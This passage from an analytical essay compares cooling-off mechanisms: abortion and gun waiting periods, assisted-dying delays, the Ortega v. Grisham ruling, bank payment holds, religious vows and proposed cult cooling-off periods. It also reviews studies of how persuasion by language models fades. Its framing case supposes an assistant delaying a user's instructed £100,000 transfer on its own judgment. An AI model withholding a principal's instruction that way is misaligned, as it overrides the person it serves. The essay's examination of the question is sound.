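Abortion studies provide more evidence about reconsideration, because one group of researchers followed individual women through the wait. In 2012 Utah became the first American state to require 72 hours between a counselling visit and an abortion. For *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (2016), Sarah Roberts and colleagues recruited 500 women at the counselling visit and interviewed 309 of them about three weeks later.

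By then 86% had had the abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. Most of the rest had miscarried, had found that they weren't pregnant, or were still trying to get an appointment. The women who no longer wanted an abortion had been more conflicted about it from the start. But the study had no comparison group without a waiting period, and an undecided woman might have changed her mind anyway between booking an appointment and keeping it. The researchers also couldn't interview 191 women, so these percentages could be too high or too low.

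The law required three days between the counselling visit and the abortion, but the average wait was eight. Waits can exceed the legal minimum because clinics don't offer every procedure every day, and because women have to arrange work, childcare and transport a second time.

In Tennessee the second trip seems to have mattered a great deal. From 2015 the state required counselling in person at least 48 hours beforehand. Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres, in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (2021), compared Tennessee with other states and found that the share of abortions taking place in the second trimester rose by more than half. Two days can't turn many first-trimester pregnancies into second-trimester ones. Two appointments at a busy and distant clinic can. The evidence on the total number of abortions was less conclusive, though it pointed to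 a fall. (Tennessee has since banned nearly all abortions, so the wait there is now largely of historical interest.)

In an older study, Theodore Joyce, Stanley Henshaw and Julia DeClerque Skatrud found that after Mississippi began enforcing a 24-hour wait with two visits in 1992, the state's residents had fewer abortions, with a larger share taking place in other states and a larger share after the twelfth week. Counting only procedures at Mississippi clinics would have missed the women who travelled and made the law seem to change more minds than it did.

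Delaying an abortion also differs from delaying a handgun purchase because the pregnancy advances during the wait, while the handgun remains available. Later abortions are more expensive and more complicated, and after some point no clinic will perform one.

### Asking for help to die

The need for time to reflect conflicts most sharply with the little time a patient may have left in cases of assisted dying. After several years of experience, Oregon and Canada both cut back waiting periods they had originally thought essential, although the irreversibility of death makes a long wait seem like an obvious safeguard.

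Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets adults with less than six months to live ask a doctor for lethal drugs that they take themselves. The Act required at least 15 days between a first and a second spoken request, and 48 hours between a written request and the prescription. Some patients asked late, or needed weeks to find a willing doctor, and died or became too ill to swallow the drugs before the 15 days ended. In 2019 legislators exempted patients whose doctors expect them to die within the waiting period. The exemption took effect in 2020, and 75 patients used it that year, about one in five of those who received a prescription.

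A rough calculation shows why so many qualified. Suppose a patient has an even chance of living another three weeks, and the same risk of death each day. The patient's chance of dying within 15 days is then 1 − 2^(−15/21), or about 39%, so a 15-day wait has roughly that chance of preventing the decision altogether. For someone with an even chance of living another six months, the figure is about 6%.

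Canada's 2016 assisted-dying law required ten clear days between a signed request and the procedure, though clinicians could shorten the wait if death or loss of mental capacity was imminent. In March 2021, Parliament removed the waiting period for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Supporters of the change said that patients had usually thought about the decision for a long time before signing, so the ten days mainly prolonged their suffering. Some patients had also refused pain relief during the wait so that they would be lucid enough to confirm their consent at the end.

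The same Canadian statute that shortened the delay for patients who were running out of time also created a much longer minimum of 90 days for assessing people who are not close to death and have years left to reconsider. Clinicians can shorten the 90 days only if the person is about to lose the capacity to consent.

### *Ortega v. Grisham*

Opponents of gun waiting periods take the objection further. John Commerford of the National Rifle Association said, "A right delayed is a right denied," according to The Shooting Wire's *New Mexico Waiting Period Law Struck Down in NRA Legal Challenge* (2026). The case he was discussing contains the fullest judicial argument so far about how a cooling-off period affects the person waiting.

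New Mexico had 550 gun deaths in 2022, more than half of them suicides. In 2024 the state introduced a seven-day wait for most gun purchases. It exempted holders of concealed-carry permits, licensed dealers, police and sales between close relatives. On the day the law took effect, Samuel Ortega, a retired law-enforcement officer who already owned several guns, paid for a handgun and passed the background check at once, but had to leave without it. Another buyer, Rebecca Scott, had a similar experience, and they both sued.

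In 2024 a federal judge, James Browning, refused to suspend the law. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, he thought that the burden was small and that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, allows cooling-off periods. In August 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed his decision by two votes to one. *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham* (2025) applies the Supreme Court's two-step test for gun laws. Judges first ask whether the Amendment's text covers the conduct in question. If it does, the government has to show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

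Judge Timothy Tymkovich, writing for the majority, reasoned from the text that nobody can keep or bear a gun without first acquiring one, so a law that blocks acquisition for a week infringes the right for a week. New Mexico replied that the burden was slight, but the majority refused to weigh it, because under Supreme Court precedent judges may not balance this right against the government's interests. The majority compared the law with a one-week cooling-off period for publishing news stories and a thirty-day wait before a defendant could seek a lawyer, delays that few people would defend on the grounds that they are temporary.

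New Mexico's best historical comparison was with old laws that barred drunk people from carrying guns. Those laws also disarmed people for a short time, until the danger had passed. The majority answered that the old laws applied to people who were actually drunk, whereas New Mexico treated everyone who wanted a gun as unstable. The state could trace waiting periods back to 1923, but the early ones existed to allow time for background checks. Waiting periods without that purpose appeared only in the 1990s.

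This objection applies to content-neutral delay in general. Such delay is attractive mainly because nobody has to judge the individual case, but for the majority that is the problem. By that reasoning, a hold on a particular case would be easier to justify than a wait for everybody.

The majority did not dispute that waits might save lives, but said the constitutional injury outweighed the benefit. In a footnote, it conceded that courts have upheld waits for abortion, sterilisation and assisted suicide, though it added that a wait on a right generally needs an exception for emergencies. New Mexico's law had no exception for buyers in danger.

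Judge Scott Matheson dissented, mainly because the same court had recently upheld a Colorado law setting a minimum age of 21 for buying a gun. That law also regulates only sales, and a buyer can satisfy it only by letting time pass. Matheson called the seven days a modest delay that leaves everyone free to own a gun. He also relied on Browning's factual findings, which the buyers did not challenge on appeal, that waits cut gun homicides by roughly 17% and that New Mexico's was likely to save about 37 lives a year. That is nearly 7% of the state's gun deaths in 2022. The studies disagree so much that the 37 is better read as one plausible estimate.

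Matheson pointed out that the buyers could have avoided the wait by getting a concealed-carry permit during the two months before the law took effect. That answers Ortega, who knew the law was coming, but it doesn't help someone who has just received a death threat, because the state may take up to 30 days after a background check to decide on a permit.

New Mexico asked all the active judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit to rehear *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025). They refused in December 2025, with only two in favor. Judge Richard Federico dissented because he thought the ruling conflicted with the Colorado decision and left lower courts with two incompatible precedents. He noted that the age limit makes some adults wait up to three years, far longer than a week. As far as he could tell, the court had never before struck down a gun law under the Second Amendment.

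For most people in New Mexico, nothing changed for another eleven months. The *Ortega Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which Browning issued in February, protected only Ortega and Scott. Searchlight New Mexico reported that Browning gave final judgment for them on 27 August, bound by the appeals court though he still disagreed with it, and that this order also covered only the two of them. NSSF, the gun industry's trade body, read the appeals ruling more broadly, telling members in its *New Mexico 7-Day Waiting Period Update* (2026) that the law was unconstitutional for anyone who clears the background check.

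The trade body and its allies then brought a new case on behalf of everyone else. On 19 November the state agreed to a court order that stops enforcement of the waiting period, according to a press release in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026). Five days later the gun-rights writer Cam Edwards reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026) that a federal court had halted enforcement.

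Other states' waiting periods are now in doubt. Colorado, which is in the same judicial circuit, was defending its three-day wait in August (Knighton 2026, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*). The statutes Matheson cites set waits ranging from three days in Colorado, Florida, Illinois and Vermont to 30 days in Minnesota.

### When a wait becomes a refusal

Commerford's slogan is too broad. Background checks also delay purchases, and Ortega and Scott did not challenge the rule for buyers whose checks hadn't cleared within three days. The majority also accepted delays from ordinary shipping. Whether a seven-day wait amounts to a denial can depend on the buyer. Ortega, who had other guns at home, lost a week's use of one more, but a first-time buyer who feared an attack that week would have lost the whole point of the purchase.

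The clearest way for this to happen is a closing window. Let *w* be the wait that the law requires, *s* the further time that people need to arrange what comes after it, and *T* the time until the option disappears. The wait amounts to a refusal whenever

*w* + *s* > *T*.

Legislators control only *w*. In Utah, *w* was three days, but *w* + *s* averaged eight. For a dying patient, *T* may be two weeks, and nobody knows it in advance. For a couple seeking a divorce, *T* is usually unlimited, although an abused spouse may need to get away at once.

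Requiring repeated visits can turn a delay into a refusal even when the window for acting stays open. A second trip takes a well-paid person in a city an afternoon. For someone who lives four hours from the clinic, is paid by the hour and has children to look after, it may take more time and money than they have. The rule therefore filters people by income and distance, which have little to do with how settled their wishes are. Letting the action go ahead after the wait unless the person cancels avoids this problem, but it also means that doing nothing no longer prevents the action.

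A waiting period can amount to a refusal for someone who can't wait, and an exception for urgent cases can prevent that. Oregon's exemption and the Korean waiver both work this way, and New Mexico's law would have been fairer to people in danger if it had included one. But someone has to decide which cases are urgent. In Oregon, a doctor can estimate how long a patient is likely to live, whereas a gun dealer can't easily check whether a customer is in danger, and an angry customer has a strong incentive to claim to be.

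The saver's transfer looks safe on most of these counts. The money stays in the account, no second trip is necessary and the cause will probably still exist in a month. If there is a real deadline, though, the calculation changes. Let *q* be the chance that the opportunity closes during the wait, and *V* what a saver whose values are their own would lose by missing it. The delay is then worth imposing when

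*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *V*.

With the earlier figures, the left side is £2,000 and *c* is £330. If there is a 5% chance of missing a matching grant that the saver values at £50,000, the new term is 0.9 × 0.05 × £50,000, or £2,250, and the delay now costs more than it saves. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. Deadlines are easy to fake, though, and a manipulator who knows that urgent payments skip the wait will make the payment seem urgent.

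## What happens when the person being delayed is certain and someone else is steering them?

Unlike most people waiting for a gun or a divorce, a fraud victim has an opponent during the wait. The fraudster can call every evening, explain why the bank is wrong and invent a deadline. Banks and police forces regularly deal with such victims, so payment fraud is the closest working precedent for a captured principal. Catholic religious orders and critics of new religious movements have faced the related problem of how to treat a person who announces a new and total conviction.

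In March 2018 a man posing as an official persuaded Fiona Philipp, a British music teacher, and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, supposedly to keep it safe from fraud. She was certain about the transfers, gave Barclays the instructions herself and confirmed them. The couple misled the bank and would not believe the police. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Barclays on the main point, holding that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly. If an instruction is clear and really comes from the customer, the bank need not ask whether it is wise.

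### Who may stop a payment

British banks normally have to complete a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have let them take longer over a suspicious one. If the saver orders the £100,000 transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the saver. By then it must also tell the saver that the payment is delayed, why, and anything it needs from them. It may use the extra time only to contact the saver or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must pay or refuse by the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order.

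The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the banks, explained what counts as reasonable grounds in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank needs "an objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment justifies questions but is not automatically suspicious. If the hold makes the customer late with a bill, the bank covers the interest and charges, but it owes nothing for an investment the customer missed. The regulations provide no appeal. A customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the hold will have ended long before anyone rules on the complaint.

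American brokerage firms have more time but can protect fewer people. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), limits Rule 2165 to customers aged 65 or over and younger adults who seem unable to protect their own interests because of an impairment. A firm that reasonably believes someone is exploiting such a customer may hold a withdrawal or a trade for 15 business days. It must start an internal review at once and, within two business days, inform everyone authorised to use the account and the customer's "trusted contact", a person the customer named in advance, except anyone it suspects. If the review supports the suspicion, the firm may add 10 business days. If it has also reported the case to a state agency or a court, it may add another 30, for a total of 55 business days, or eleven weeks. An agency or court can end the hold sooner or extend it. The rule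 does not require firms to act, and it gives the customer no separate appeal.

In Singapore, the police decide whether to intervene under the Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs describes the rules in *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An officer can issue a restriction order on reasonable belief that a person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow it for one, and that the order is necessary to protect them. Police must first have exhausted other ways of convincing the person. The order normally goes to the country's seven major retail banks, which then block the person's transfers, cash machine use and credit. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of 180 days. The person can apply to the police for money to live on. They can also appeal to the Commissioner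 of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

None of these rules would clearly cover the saver. The British rule requires suspected fraud or dishonesty, and the Singaporean one requires a scammer. A group that sincerely believes in its cause and spends the money as promised may not meet either test, even if it worked hard to persuade the saver. FINRA's definition of exploitation is wider, because it includes using "undue influence" to gain control of someone's money, but the saver would have to be at least 65 or impaired. Payment holds therefore avoid judging the customer's values only by judging the recipient's conduct.

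### What the figures show

Singapore police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer. The other two had lapsed after all five extensions.

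Of the three orders that had ended, only one ended with the police satisfied that the danger was over. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the two people whose orders ran out may also have changed their minds. But the police judged that at least two people needed the full six months of protection, which is much longer than the three to 14 days that most consumer laws allow.

Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. These people had to ask because the banks can't easily allow some payments and block others. The banks told the government that doing so would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize those changes. The ministry did not publish estimates of how much money the orders saved or how many orders were made by mistake.

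Singapore's scam losses fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. A dozen orders can't explain much of the drop, since the country recorded 26,587 scam cases in the first half of 2024. The police credit other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams.

British figures are larger but harder to connect to holds. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025. Customers never wanted to make those payments, so the figure excludes cases like Philipp's. The relevant category is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. Around 185,000 cases in 2024 led to losses of just over £450 million, according to the page introducing Gathergood's *Using behavioural economics to understand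 and prevent authorised push payments fraud*. The average loss was about £2,400 a case, far below the saver's £100,000.

The consultancy Frontier Economics found that losses from comparable APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between April–December 2023 and the nine months from October 2024. But its *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) excluded the law on delayed payments, and it attributes much of the fall to a rule that took effect in the same month as the holds and makes banks reimburse most victims. UK Finance, which counts cases differently, found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Frontier sorts scams by payment date and had to leave out recent ones that victims had not yet reported, so it draws no conclusions about what has happened since the change to long-running scams, in which a manipulator has had months to work on somebody.

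The reimbursement rule also gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. A bank may have to help repay up to £85,000 if it lets a fraudulent payment through, but it owes only interest and charges if it wrongly holds a payment. The FCA expects banks to record how long each hold lasted and whether they eventually paid, but there appears to be no official national count of wrongful holds. Frontier found that checks had added friction to some payments, but it found limited evidence of wider harm. The FCA still told banks in March 2026 to make sure account freezes were not disproportionate, according to Browne Jacobson's *FCA retail banking regulatory priorities*.

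Some wrongful holds are unavoidable because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 large payments are fraudulent, and a bank's system flags 80 of those along with 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 999 honest payments, so about 93% of the payments it stops will be honest. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens in any search for something uncommon. The flag is still useful because a flagged payment has about a 1 in 13 chance of being fraudulent, compared with 1 in 1,000 for large payments overall. That may justify a phone call and perhaps a few days' wait, but hardly a six-month freeze.

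American regulators have repeatedly found their holds too short. Rule 2165 originally allowed holds of up to 25 business days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) describes a 2020 survey in which 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve some matter within that time. FINRA raised the maximum to 55 business days in 2022. In August 2026, it announced that it was asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a maximum of 145 business days, or 29 weeks, and a new "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any age whom a firm believes to be targets of fraud. FINRA's *Notices* listed no adoption up to the start of December.

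The main reason for the longer holds is that investigators are slow. Adult protective services, the state agencies that investigate abuse of older people, can take more than a year on a financial case. FINRA hasn't tried to establish how long a deceived customer takes to recognize the deception. It concedes that some customers will think the intrusion of a hold outweighs its protection, and that some will move their money elsewhere.

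### How fraudsters use the wait

A fraudster who expects the bank to intervene can prepare the victim for it. Typically the fraudster supplies a cover story, such as a new kitchen or a loan to a nephew, and warns that bank staff will try to block the payment, perhaps claiming that they are in on the crime. When the bank does call, the fraudster seems more credible for having predicted it. The customer's answers are also poor evidence, because a well-coached victim may give the same ones as a customer making a genuine payment.

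Banks respond by relying less on what the customer tells them. They can ask the recipient's bank about the account, although British banks told the FCA in 2024 that they had no shared system or legal framework for exchanging details of delayed payments. American brokers can call the customer's trusted contact if the customer has named one, as 42% of respondents had in FINRA's 2024 investor survey. British branch staff can also call the police to come and speak to a customer at the counter, under the Banking Protocol.

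If one bank refuses, the victim may just use another. Singapore guards against this by sending the order to all the major banks at once. Respondents to the FCA's consultation were most worried about victims switching banks when they had come to trust the fraudster. They wanted permission to spend the four days talking the customer out of the payment as well as investigating it, and the FCA confirmed that the regulation does not prevent this. A British minister had promised that the delay would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell", in a statement quoted by EMM Legal.

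Splitting a large payment into smaller ones is another way around a delay. Twenty payments of £5,000 attract less attention than one of £100,000, which is a problem for any rule based on the size of an action. In Britain, each payment is a separate order, and the bank needs grounds for suspecting each one. FINRA already lets firms restrict a whole account, as long as they have a way to let legitimate payments, such as regular bills, go through.

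The British delay applies only to sterling payments made wholly within the United Kingdom, so it would not have covered Philipp's transfers. Frontier estimates that losses from international scams outside the reimbursement rule have grown by £39 million a year since 2023, and those from cryptocurrency scams by roughly £94 million. Stronger domestic controls may have pushed some of this fraud into those channels.

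Claims of urgency work less well against holds than against waiting periods that exempt urgent cases, such as Oregon's. The three payment rules have no fast track for customers who say they are in a hurry, and investigators can treat the hurry itself as a warning sign. The FBI describes a false sense of urgency or isolation as one of scammers' most common tactics. This suspicion hurts honest customers who really are in a hurry, such as someone about to lose a house purchase.

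A fraudster's simplest response to a delay is to keep talking to the victim, and one who has posed as a lover for six months can do so for four more days. *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* (The Standard) reports that a minister arguing for Singapore's law cited a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. FINRA hopes that its speed bump will let firms reach customers "away from perpetrator influence", and Singapore's police consider whether a victim is still in touch with the scammer, according to *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (The Star, 2025). But all three rules freeze money without stopping the calls, so whether the victim reconsiders depends on who is more persuasive during the freeze. The Singapore police may use extensions to collect more evidence or bring in relatives, which suggests that they don't expect time alone to be enough.

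### Vows in stages

Catholic religious orders also delay people who are certain, but without suspecting them of being deceived. People who join an order eventually promise poverty, chastity and obedience for life. The Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law requires everyone to reach that promise in stages, however strong their sense of vocation.

The first required stage is the novitiate, a trial of at least 12 months and normally no more than two years. Novices, who must be at least 17, live in the community and learn its way of life without making vows. They can leave whenever they like, and the order can dismiss them. Canon law treats an admission as invalid if it resulted from force, grave fear or deceit.

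Novices who ask to continue then take temporary vows if the order judges them suitable. These last between three and six years, or up to nine with extensions. When they expire, the person is free to leave. Someone who wants to leave earlier needs a grave reason and permission from the order's head. To take perpetual vows, a person must be at least 21 and have spent at least three years under temporary ones. They can still leave after that, but only for the most serious reasons, and in many orders only with permission from Rome.

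Going from entering the novitiate to making a lifelong commitment therefore takes at least about four years. Throughout that time, the default is to leave. Temporary vows lapse unless the person freely asks to renew them or to make perpetual ones, so, unlike a doorstep buyer with regrets, someone whose conviction has faded doesn't have to cancel anything.

The Church is equally careful with property. Before their first vows, members hand management of their property to someone they choose and decide who will receive the income, but they remain the owners. They must make a will before perpetual vows at the latest. If their order requires them to give up ownership altogether, they sign the renunciation before perpetual vows, and it takes effect only on the day they make those vows.

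Under these rules, the saver could give the cause the income on the £100,000 while keeping the capital. At 4%, that would be £4,000 a year, or £16,000 over four years. The saver could act on the new conviction from the first day and still have the full £100,000 if the conviction faded.

Older Church law was stricter. In 1563 the Council of Trent forbade families to give a monastery anything from a novice's property before the final commitment, except the cost of food and clothing. The bishops feared that novices would be unable to leave if the monastery had most of what they owned and they could not easily recover it. The 1917 Code made any renunciation of property during the novitiate void. A gift of £100,000 could make it similarly hard for the saver to turn back.

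The Council of Trent also required the bishop or his deputy to examine a girl before she took the habit or made her vows, to find out whether anyone had forced or misled her and whether she knew what she was doing. The suspect was often her own family, since placing her in a convent could cost less than marrying her off.

But the novitiate is a flawed safeguard against manipulation, because it keeps recruits inside the community whose influence it might need to test. A novice who is away for more than three months has to start again, and the superiors who judge the novice's suitability belong to the order that wants new members. The superiors have some reason to be selective, since they may have to support and live with an unsuitable member for fifty years. Even so, a novice whose conviction depends on the community's constant encouragement could easily pass such a trial.

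The trial is better at catching mistakes about what the life is like. Someone who loves the idea of monastic life may discover in the novitiate that they can't bear the early mornings or the obedience. That discovery is useful whether the vocation was sincere, imagined or planted, and nobody has to decide which in advance.

### Delgado's proposal for recruits to "cults"

In the 1970s many American parents believed that new religious movements had taken over their children's minds. Some hired "deprogrammers", who seized adult converts, shut them in a room and argued with them until they renounced the group. In *Religious Totalism* (1977), Richard Delgado looked for legal remedies that could be gentler than deprogramming and come earlier.

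Delgado, a law professor, argued that some groups arranged recruitment so that newcomers never had full information and a clear head at the same time. A guest at the first dinner can think clearly but doesn't know who the hosts are or what they will ask for later. Weeks later the guest knows, but isolation, lack of sleep and group pressure have made it harder to refuse. Each step may look voluntary, but the person never gave informed consent to the whole process.

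Delgado suggested measures including compulsory disclosure, procedures for requesting rescue and a mandatory cooling-off period, during which new recruits would have to spend time away from the group to consider their position and take advice. Unlike a payment hold, this would interrupt the influence itself. It also addresses the problem Delgado identified, because it is meant to give recruits knowledge and a clear head at the same time, before they commit further.

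In a later article on the same theme, Delgado acknowledged that proof of members' consent would greatly weaken the case for intervention, because the law hesitates to call something a harm if the supposed victim accepts it freely or doesn't regard it as harmful. He also tried another argument there, comparing life in some groups with slavery, which the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Nobody can lawfully become a slave, even by agreeing to it, so on this theory the state might not have to decide whether the convert had joined willingly.

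Critics replied in the same issue of the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change. *Extemporaneous Remarks* argues that even with the comparison, someone still has to decide whether the member surrendered willingly. And if a group persuades a member to chant, the First Amendment protects both the suggestion and the wish to follow it.

The sociologist Thomas Robbins pointed to a difficulty in deciding which groups' recruits must wait. People applied the word "cult" to so many different movements that "a 'cult' is any group stigmatized as a 'cult.'" If officials choose the groups, they will delay recruits to unpopular religions but not to established ones. If the rule covers every demanding organisation, it will also apply to monasteries, and perhaps the army. Selective rules became harder to defend in 1982, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Larson v. Valente* against a Minnesota law that imposed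 reporting duties on some religious groups, including the Unification Church, but not others.

Judges had already considered the objection in a more coercive setting. In 1977 parents in California obtained temporary guardianship over five adult members of the Unification Church so that deprogrammers could work on them. An appeals court set the orders aside, reasoning that a judge can't decide whether faith or coercive persuasion changed someone without questioning the faith itself. In 1980 and 1981 New York's legislature passed bills allowing similar guardianships, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both. No American state seems to have adopted Delgado's cooling-off period for recruits.

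Researchers also disputed the idea that recruits were helpless. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, so the church's methods were not irresistible, and many of those who did join later left of their own accord. The psychologist Dick Anthony argued that deprogramming ignored converts' own reasons for joining, and proposed voluntary counselling instead.

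Barker's figures refute the strongest claims about brainwashing, but they don't show that the tenth who joined did so freely. Most people ignore a fraudster's message too, and those who pay are still victims. A cooling-off period would be worthwhile even if most people could resist the recruiters' methods, as long as a fair number of recruits had joined because of deception or exhaustion and would leave once they could think about it elsewhere.

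Courts later found deception easier to handle than belief. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), California's Supreme Court let two former members sue the Unification Church over claims that recruiters had hidden the church's identity from them. One of them could also try to recover $6,000 he had given the church. The court could examine what the recruiters had told the newcomers without ruling on the church's teachings. British banks have a similar advantage when they look for dishonesty, but not when the persuader is sincere.

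Delgado moved towards stronger intervention in *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984), which defended deprogramming for members who could not understand or overcome the deception and coercion that had led them to join. Deprogramming is a much larger step than a pause, because someone sets out to change the member's beliefs and holds the member until it works.

### Testing a conviction with or without the persuader

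| | Payment holds | Novitiate and temporary vows | Delgado's cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected fraud or exploitation | Everyone who enters | Recruitment by certain religious groups |
| Length | Up to four business days in Britain, 55 in the US and 180 calendar days in Singapore | About four years at least | A temporary break |
| Contact with the influencer | Can continue | Must continue | Stops for the length of the break |
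| Who decides | The bank, the broker or the police, until the hold ends | The entrant and the order, who must both agree | The state imposes the break, and the recruit then chooses |

The length of each delay partly reflects who accepts it. Entrants know about the four years when they apply, and the order itself imposes the wait, so no outsider accuses anybody of manipulation. The state can't easily make a customer wait that long when they want to make a payment tomorrow. This helps explain why Singapore reserves its six months for a handful of people whom no other argument has persuaded.

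Contact with the cause's members matters more for what the assistant can learn from the delay. If the saver still supports the cause after a month of daily calls from them, the assistant learns that the conviction survives with their help. A month away from them would better test whether the saver holds it independently. Even that test could mislead, because relatives who dislike the cause could press their view unopposed, and a sincere convert may also need the company of other supporters to stay committed.

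Separation is also the hardest condition for a bank or an assistant to arrange. Either can hold the money, but neither can lawfully keep a competent adult away from their friends. During a hold, the saver would stay as close to the persuaders as a novice does to the order, and would have only days or weeks to discover what a novice has years to discover.

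## Do changed values fade if action is postponed?

A wait protects the saver only if, before it ends, the new conviction weakens or the saver learns something that bears on it. In the calculation for the saver's case, *r* was the chance that a saver with planted values decides against the transfer during the wait, and I guessed its value of 1 in 5. No experiment seems to have measured *r* for anyone in the saver's position. But researchers have measured how quickly anger, political opinions, moral judgements and religious commitments change, and the speeds differ greatly.

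### Anger

Much of the laboratory work on cooling off uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum such as €10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many people reject offers of €1 or €2 even though this leaves them poorer, and anger at the proposer seems to be one reason.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the game. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer, and the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Of those who answered at once, nobody accepted €1 and 16% accepted €2. After the questionnaire, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. It made no difference whether the questions were about favourite colours, logic puzzles or social justice. Each condition had only 42 pairs, and only some responders got a low offer, so the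 percentages are rough, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

A longer wait had a much smaller effect in an online experiment with 1,250 people. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, let proposers offer either an equal split or 8:2 in their own favour. Responders answered at once, then received an email 24 hours later inviting them to reconsider. Some played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with €500 prizes. The table shows how many rejected the 8:2 split.

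| Payment | Responders offered 8:2 | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% |

The fall in the lottery group is significant on the one-sided test the researchers used, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The fall in the cash group could easily be chance. After a night's sleep, nine of the 40 cash players who had rejected the offer accepted it, but six of the 54 who had accepted it rejected it.

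Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people think the stakes are high. The two groups reported similar emotions when they made their final decisions, so calming down can't explain the pattern alone. Of the 11 lottery players who relented, nine said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. They apparently used the day to think about what they could gain.

The ten-minute wait had a larger effect than the day-long one, possibly because people dislike reversing themselves and the online players, unlike the Maastricht students, had already answered when their wait began. The saver, who has already told the assistant to send the money, is more like the online players.

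Delay also seems to affect some motives more than others. *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) again found fewer rejections in the ultimatum game after a delay, but no effect in the investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. So delay weakened the wish to punish meanness but not the wish to repay trust, which is closer to the saver's wish to give.

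Very short delays can even make people harsher. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, made players wait between one and 15 seconds before responding. With longer waits, players rejected mildly unfair 60:40 splits more often. These delays are much shorter than a cooling-off period, but the result is a reason not to assume that waiting always makes people milder.

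That assumption seems to be common. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, asked members of the public to set limits for someone playing a risky game for high stakes. These rule-makers expected a day's wait to make the average player more cautious. The experiment measured this belief, not its accuracy.

### Opinions after talking to an AI

The saver is calm and has been persuaded, so studies of persuasion are more relevant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues in total and lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers questioned participants again a month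 after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

An earlier paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found no fading over a longer period. In the study, 2,190 Americans each explained a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. Perhaps people go on doubting a factual claim once they have seen it refuted, but are more likely to return to an old opinion about policy because of everything else they hear about politics.

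The longest follow-up so far found that most of the persuasive effect had faded. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI persuaders with human ones, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In September 2026 they questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, which had typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

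The same team also tested giving, which is closer to the saver's case. They gave participants £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Right after talking to an AI, people gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect of the first conversation. If the original donors had been made to wait that long, much of the extra money might never have reached the charity. The saver's case is still very different, because it involves £100,000 and months of conversations rather than £1 and ten minutes.

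### How much fades in three days?

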